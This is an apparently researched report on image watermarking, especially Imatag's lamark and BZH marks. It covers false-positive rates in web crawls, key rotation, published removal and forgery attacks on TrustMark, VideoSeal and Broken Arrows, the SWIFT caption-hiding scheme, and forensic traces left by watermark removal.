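Whitening could make a large difference here. A multi-bit detector usually reports a mark if enough bits match the expected message. With 48 bits, at least 41 would match by chance about three times in ten million if each bit from an unmarked image were a fair coin toss. Real detectors often favour one value for some bits, and IMATAG warned that its p-values for the open-source mark DCTDWT were only indicative for this reason. Gesny and Giboulot whitened the outputs of TrustMark and Meta's Videoseal before applying the cone formula. They also left out TrustMark's error-correcting codes, so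 their TrustMark detector differed from the one Adobe supplies.

Krawetz's TrustMark result is thus weak evidence about a whitened detector such as BZH. Stable Signature is more similar to BZH, and according to Imatag, its developers at Meta and Inria whitened its outputs. But the Stable Signature finding can't be used to check BZH's p-values because it lacks a false-positive rate and a description of the set-up. The TrustMark figure is still a good reason for a customer to ask Imatag how many marks lamark finds in, say, ten million unmarked pictures.

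### False positives in a web crawl

The number of false reports a monitoring service's customers can expect depends on how many images it searches. The crawl in Fstoppers' 2018 review covered 107,457,287 images. With a false-positive limit of 10⁻³, a detector looking for one key would report about 107,000 of them by mistake. At 10⁻⁶ there would be about 107 mistakes, and at 10⁻¹² about 0.0001, or one in roughly 9,300 crawls of that size.

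A p-value of one in a million can therefore be poor evidence that a picture found on the web is marked. If the crawl contained one genuine copy and the detector produced 107 false positives, fewer than 1% of its detections would be correct. Since the reviewer received only one "certified" result, Imatag probably used a much stricter limit than 10⁻⁶ or ran the watermark detector on only a small part of the crawl.

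Searching for more keys raises the chance of a false positive. If each test has a false-positive rate of α, the chance of at least one false positive among N independent keys is 1 − (1−α)^N, which is close to N · α when N · α is small. The table shows the expected number of false reports from the 2018 crawl.

| Limit per test | 1 key | 1,000 keys | 1 million keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 107 | 107,000 | 107 million |
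| 10⁻⁹ | 0.1 | 107 | 107,000 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 107 |

A separate key for every picture would be impractical for a large agency. dpa Picture Alliance would need more than 300 million keys, and testing them all on the 2018 crawl would take about 3 × 10¹⁶ tests and produce some 32,000 false reports, even at a false-positive rate of 10⁻¹² per test. Running the detector again on a mirrored copy doubles the number of tests, as does using a second key. For security, IMATAG recommends using several keys, changing them frequently, and running detection with all of them.

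A multi-bit message lets a service use one key for many pictures, but it does not prevent false positives. If all 2⁴⁸ messages of 48 bits are valid, any random output is a valid identifier, so the detector needs another way to recognise unmarked images. One option is to reserve 20 of the bits as a fixed check pattern. An unmarked image would match the pattern by chance about one time in a million, and the remaining 28 bits could still identify 268 million pictures. The one-in-a-million rate holds only if the bits from unmarked images behave like fair coin tosses.

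Visual search can reduce the number of tests much further, because a service can first find which catalogue pictures resemble a crawled image and then check only for their watermarks. Vukotić and colleagues proposed combining image search with watermark detection because image search alone yields many false positives. Imatag's monitoring service uses both, but the company has not published the order of the steps or lamark's limit.

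Leak tracing is statistically much easier because it involves one picture and a short list of recipients. Vukotić and colleagues also showed that the formula is exact here, even without perfect whitening, if the keys are random. They treated the picture's vector as fixed and calculated the chance that a randomly drawn key would lie close to it. This only requires the keys to be evenly spread, which the designer can guarantee. If a manufacturer gives five partners independent random keys and sets a false-positive limit of 10⁻⁶ per key, the chance that a leaked picture accidentally matches any of the four innocent partners is at most about four in a million.

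## Deliberate removal, copying and forgery

A tiny, carefully calculated change can remove a mark that survives heavy noise. A website that compresses a photograph changes millions of pixel values without targeting the watermark, and most of that change has no effect on the detector's score. An attacker can put the whole change in the direction that lowers the score fastest. A colour picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels has about three million values, and random noise spread over all of them typically has only about 1/1,800 of its length in that direction.

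*Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content* (Fritz, 2026), a study for the European Commission, lists three aims an attacker might have: removing a mark, forging one on an unmarked picture, and extracting the secret key. Removing the mark stops a photo agency from using it to track the picture. Forgery can make a real news photo look AI-generated, or put an innocent partner's mark on a leaked picture. An attacker who has the key may be able to remove and forge marks. Robustness can make forgery easier, because a detector that tolerates edits will also accept a marked picture that someone has slightly altered.

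*Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* (Gesny and Giboulot, 2026) separates two weaknesses that researchers often group together as "security". An attacker may be able to work out the key from marked pictures or to fool the detector's neural network without the key, and a secret key helps only with the first of these.

### Access to the embedder and detector

In its 2024 post, IMATAG describes how an attacker could use each kind of access to a watermarking system. Anyone with the embedder can mark a real photograph and pass it off as generated, or make enough marked pictures to learn to detect the mark. Anyone with the full detector can read the signal in a marked picture and train a new embedder to reproduce it. Someone who gets only yes-or-no answers from the detector can still build an imitation of it and attack the real one. The company recommends keeping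 the embedder and detector secret and limiting who can get the detector's answers.

A mark meant to prove a picture's origin is more useful if more people can check it, as users of the browser plugin could in AFP's election test, but wider access also lets more people probe the detector.

The public demonstration, which Imatag calls insecure, breaks most of these rules. Its key is fixed and public, and anyone can download the decoder that adds the mark. The generator's original, unmarked decoder is also public, which makes it easy to erase the mark or move it to another picture. Imatag could also release the small detector without exposing other keys, since there was little left to protect.

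On forgery, the post argues that a real photo is no longer authentic once someone has run it through the marked decoder, because the decoder has processed it. Anyone can download the decoder, and a detection proves only that a picture has passed through it. The post's argument doesn't help a photographer whose real picture has been labelled as AI-generated in this way.

### The cost of changing keys

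A fixed key gives attackers unlimited time and examples. IMATAG would ideally change the key after every use, like a one-time password, but says that this would make detection intractable and less robust. The detector would have to try every key used so far, because a picture doesn't show which key was used to mark it.

An agency that changed its key every day for ten years would have about 3,650 keys. To keep the overall false-positive rate at one in a million, it would have to limit the rate for each test to about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. For a detector that outputs 256 numbers, BZH's formula shows that this raises the required correlation from 0.30 to 0.38. The detector would then miss the watermark in a heavily compressed copy with a correlation of 0.35, which it would have detected if the agency had only one key. Computing time is probably a smaller problem at this scale, because BZH's network can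 process the picture once and then compare the result with every key.

Changing keys often limits the damage from a stolen key to the pictures marked with it. But the agency can't recall those pictures once it has published them, and it has to keep checking for the old key to find copies of them. When the mark is built into an image generator, each new key also requires fine-tuning the decoder again. This is one reason Imatag considers keys easier to manage when the mark is added after the image is made.

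### The claim that the mark cannot be reverse engineered

The post ends by recommending lamark to customers who want the best security as well as the best balance between visibility and robustness. The post's benchmark covers only ordinary edits, so it provides no evidence on security. The TrustRadius listing goes further, claiming that the mark "cannot be reverse engineered". No public test of lamark appears to support or refute this.

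A secret design may slow attackers down, but security engineers usually assume it will leak. According to Kerckhoffs's principle, a system should remain secure even when everything except the key is public. Part of lamark's design may already be public. Gesny and Giboulot cite a 2018 work by Chappelier, Desoubeaux and Jonathan Delhumeau as an example of tracing content with zero-bit marks. Its French title, about recording multimedia content and detecting a mark in it, suggests that it is a patent. If it is one and it covers lamark, the security claim has to rest mainly on the key.

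### Neural marks against Broken Arrows

Gesny and Giboulot tested whether modern watermarks are better than older ones by attacking Meta's VideoSeal, Adobe's TrustMark and Broken Arrows, the 2008 scheme with secret cones. They marked 200 photographs of 1024 by 1024 pixels at 42 dB, using a new key for each photograph, and set the false-positive rate at one in a million. An attack succeeded if the detector no longer reported the mark. They measured the damage as the PSNR between the marked and attacked pictures.

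With full access to the detector, attackers removed the two neural marks with changes near 60 dB. That is about a quarter of a level per pixel value, roughly the error from rounding to whole numbers and an eighth of the change the watermark itself makes. Removing Broken Arrows required changes of about 40 dB, or 2.6 levels, even though the attacker also had the key. Gesny and Giboulot attribute the difference to blind spots in the neural detectors. These networks learn from a limited set of pictures, so some small changes make them miss a mark, and an attacker with access to the network's internals can easily find those changes.

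In the next test, attackers got only yes-or-no answers, up to 2,000 per picture. Every attack could still succeed, but the change needed was nearly 15 dB smaller for the neural marks than for Broken Arrows, a factor of more than five.

Broken Arrows, the older scheme, loses some or all of its advantage when attackers have no access to the detector. Against attackers who used a stand-in detector to guide their changes, it was the most robust as long as picture quality stayed above 35 dB, but VideoSeal did better when the attackers accepted a worse picture. One attack shrank and rebuilt the image, which filtered out the medium-scale detail where Broken Arrows hides its signal. Attackers without any feedback had to degrade the picture to 30 dB or less, a typical error of about eight levels per pixel value, to remove any of the three marks. VideoSeal was marginally the most robust against these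 attacks. The only ordinary edit that had an effect was JPEG compression at quality 5, an extremely low setting, and it defeated only TrustMark.

The comparison left out crops, rotations and other geometric edits. Gesny and Giboulot argue that dividing the picture into patches or realigning it can help any watermark survive such edits. But resistance to them is the main appeal of neural marks, and cropping is one of the most common edits to press photos. Gesny and Giboulot also converted VideoSeal and TrustMark to zero-bit marks, although both were designed to carry long messages. The results are good evidence that neural detectors are easier to attack, but they give an agency little reason to prefer a scheme from 2008.

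They tested neither BZH nor lamark. BZH has a neural detector and descends from HiDDeN, as the modern designs do, so it may well have similar weaknesses. Unlike those designs, however, it derives its signal from a key. In their later paper, Gesny and Giboulot argue that VideoSeal, TrustMark and Pixel Seal have no security in the narrow sense because they have no secret key, so anyone with the software can learn to forge another user's message. Their own proposal adds a key to a neural watermark and carries up to 656 bits, compared with 256 for the best existing system with the same network. Imatag has not revealed whether lamark uses a neural network, so there is no similar basis for inferring its weaknesses.

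### SWIFT: hiding a caption in the picture

Someone who edits a marked picture may want the mark to survive, because it lends credibility to the altered version. *SWIFT* (Evennou, Chappelier and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem by hiding a description of the original picture in its pixels. Evennou and Chappelier worked for Imatag, and co-authors Kijak and Furon worked for the IRISA research centre in Rennes. SWIFT is a research prototype, and no public source connects it to lamark.

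1. A captioning model describes the picture in words.
2. A language model helps to compress the caption without loss. Fine-tuning it on 2,000 captions reduced the average length from 75 to 45 bits.
3. The system uses a secret key to turn these bits into a vector of 256 numbers with length one.
4. A network derived from HiDDeN hides the vector in the picture at a fixed PSNR.
5. The recipient, who has the same key, recovers the caption and a p-value, and compares the caption with what the picture now shows.

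SWIFT splits the message into short blocks and derives all the signals from one key. If every possible message had its own key, the recipient would have to test 2^N keys for an N-bit message, which would increase false positives.

They tested it on 2,022 pictures, using six harmless versions and four AI-edited versions of each. The table shows how often the recipient recovered the whole caption without error. TrustMark carried the same compressed captions.

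| Change to the picture | SWIFT, 40 dB | SWIFT, 42 dB | TrustMark, 41.6 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 95.1% | 95.7% |
| JPEG quality 50 | 96.2% | 93.5% | 93.2% |
| Resize to 128 pixels | 95.1% | 91.3% | 0% |
| 40% crop | 82.4% | 76.7% | 91.9% |
| Random noise | 75.5% | 65.4% | 17.2% |
| AI edits, by type | 64–70% | 45–50% | 38–48% |

SWIFT's clear lead on AI edits comes from the 40 dB version, which changes the picture more than TrustMark does. That version's mark was visible on a plate in one of the paper's sample pictures. At 42 dB the lead is small. TrustMark survived crops better than SWIFT.

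The recipient can use the p-value to decide whether to trust a caption, but a strict limit rejects many captions. With the limit set at 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶, every accepted caption was correct, but the recipient could accept only 66% of captions from unedited pictures, 42% after harmless edits and 18% after AI edits. A missing caption is poor evidence of tampering, because compression or cropping may have destroyed it.

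A caption could also expose a copied mark, since a mark moved to an unrelated picture would carry the wrong description. However, short captions omit detail, and an edit that changes a face or a street sign may leave the description accurate. The paper also does not specify how a platform would automatically compare the caption with the picture. Sender and recipient share the key, so anyone who can read the mark can also forge it, and a news agency could not give the key to the public. Evennou and colleagues base their security claim on the secrecy of the key and report no attempts at forgery.

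The closest later work, *Semantic Watermarking for Malicious Image Manipulation Detection* (Kim, Baek and Park, 2026), does not provide an independent check either. Kim, Baek and Park call SWIFT the closest concurrent work but did not test it against their own system. They note that text compression of the kind SWIFT uses fails badly after a single bit error. Their system hides a 100-bit summary of the picture's content instead of a caption, and is trained to tolerate wrong bits.

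### Reviews and benchmarks of the wider field

Fritz reviewed signed metadata, plain metadata labels, watermarks and detectors of AI-generated images for the Commission, and found that none is a complete solution in all contexts. The conclusions are Fritz's own, not an official position. Fritz writes that watermarks that require fine-tuning the generator, such as Stable Signature, often reduce image quality and have weak resistance to attacks that regenerate the picture. This criticism applies to the basic method of Imatag's demonstration, but the review's survey of image watermarks does not discuss Imatag's version or lamark.

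*WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent benchmark, also found no watermark that performed best on every test. It tested 32 watermarks against 34 kinds of edit and attack, using 2,000 source images and a false-positive rate of one in ten thousand. Many modern watermarks survived moderate compression, blur and small crops, but many of these failed when the image was rotated by anything other than a right angle. The most destructive attacks rebuilt the image with a generative model, which replaced most of the signal in watermarks added after the image was made. Some watermarks built into the generator survived much better, especially two that shape the random noise from which the generator starts, which Stable Signature does not do.

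Broken Arrows did well in Gesny and Giboulot's tests, but the older frequency-based marks did poorly in WARP. This may be because the weakest of those marks used much simpler designs, and because WARP included geometric edits that Gesny and Giboulot left out.

Abud and colleagues also marked pictures twice. With most methods, a second mark of the same kind effectively erased the first. If the method used a key, the first mark could survive a second made with a different key, although only one method resisted strongly. AFP and dpa Picture Alliance are both Imatag customers, so a photograph that passes through both agencies could end up with two Imatag marks. WARP's main results include Stable Signature in its original form but neither BZH nor lamark, so they don't show whether the first Imatag mark would remain readable.

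### Traces left by removal

Even a successful attack may leave evidence. In *The Forensic Cost of Watermark Removal*, Evennou and Kijak (2026) trained a network to recognise pictures from which someone had tried to remove a watermark. Evennou works for Imatag, which has an interest in showing that removal is risky, but the two researchers tested VideoSeal and TrustMark, not an Imatag product. They watermarked 5,000 photographs at about 40 dB and applied four removal methods, which defeated the watermark detector in 79–100% of cases.

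When Evennou and Kijak allowed 1% false positives, their network detected between 67.5% and 99.8% of the attacked pictures, depending on the removal method. At 0.1%, the range fell to between 25.3% and 81.5%, so the network missed about three in four pictures attacked with the least conspicuous method. At that rate, a platform that checks a million clean pictures a day would still wrongly flag about a thousand of them, while a watermark detector set to a false positive rate of one in a million would wrongly flag about one. The network was also much worse at recognising the two cleaner removal methods when it had not seen them in training. Evennou and Kijak therefore suggest using it to select pictures for a second review when volumes are large.

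Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026), who have no link to Imatag, found stronger traces of removal. In *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, they trained a separate detector for each of six removal methods and caught at least 99% of the altered pictures with a false-positive target of 1%. In a further test of five methods, only one of 750 pictures lost its watermark, stayed close to the original and escaped detection. The detectors had an advantage because each was trained for the method it had to detect.

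JPEG compression, which most pictures undergo online, weakens the traces that watermark removal leaves. For one removal method, Goonatilake and Ateniese's detector caught 74.5% of pictures at JPEG quality 75 with 1% false positives, and about 28% at quality 85 with 0.1% false positives. They also proved that, under idealised assumptions, removal can leave no trace, though they don't know how to build such an attack for real watermarks.

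*Vanishing Watermarks* (2026) reports no obvious, consistent artefacts after AI-based removal. However, it mentions a dedicated trace detector only as a possibility, and a trained network can detect patterns that people miss. Telling an attack from harmless editing is harder. *RemTraceNet* (2026), another trace detector, distinguishes images altered by specified attacks from clean ones, but its experiments do not cover every kind of ordinary processing.

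None of these four studies reports a test on an Imatag mark. If lamark's removal did leave traces, they could help a platform decide which pictures to examine more closely. They would be much less useful to a manufacturer with a leaked photo, because they might show that someone had attacked the mark but would not restore the identifier needed to tell which of the five partners leaked the photo.
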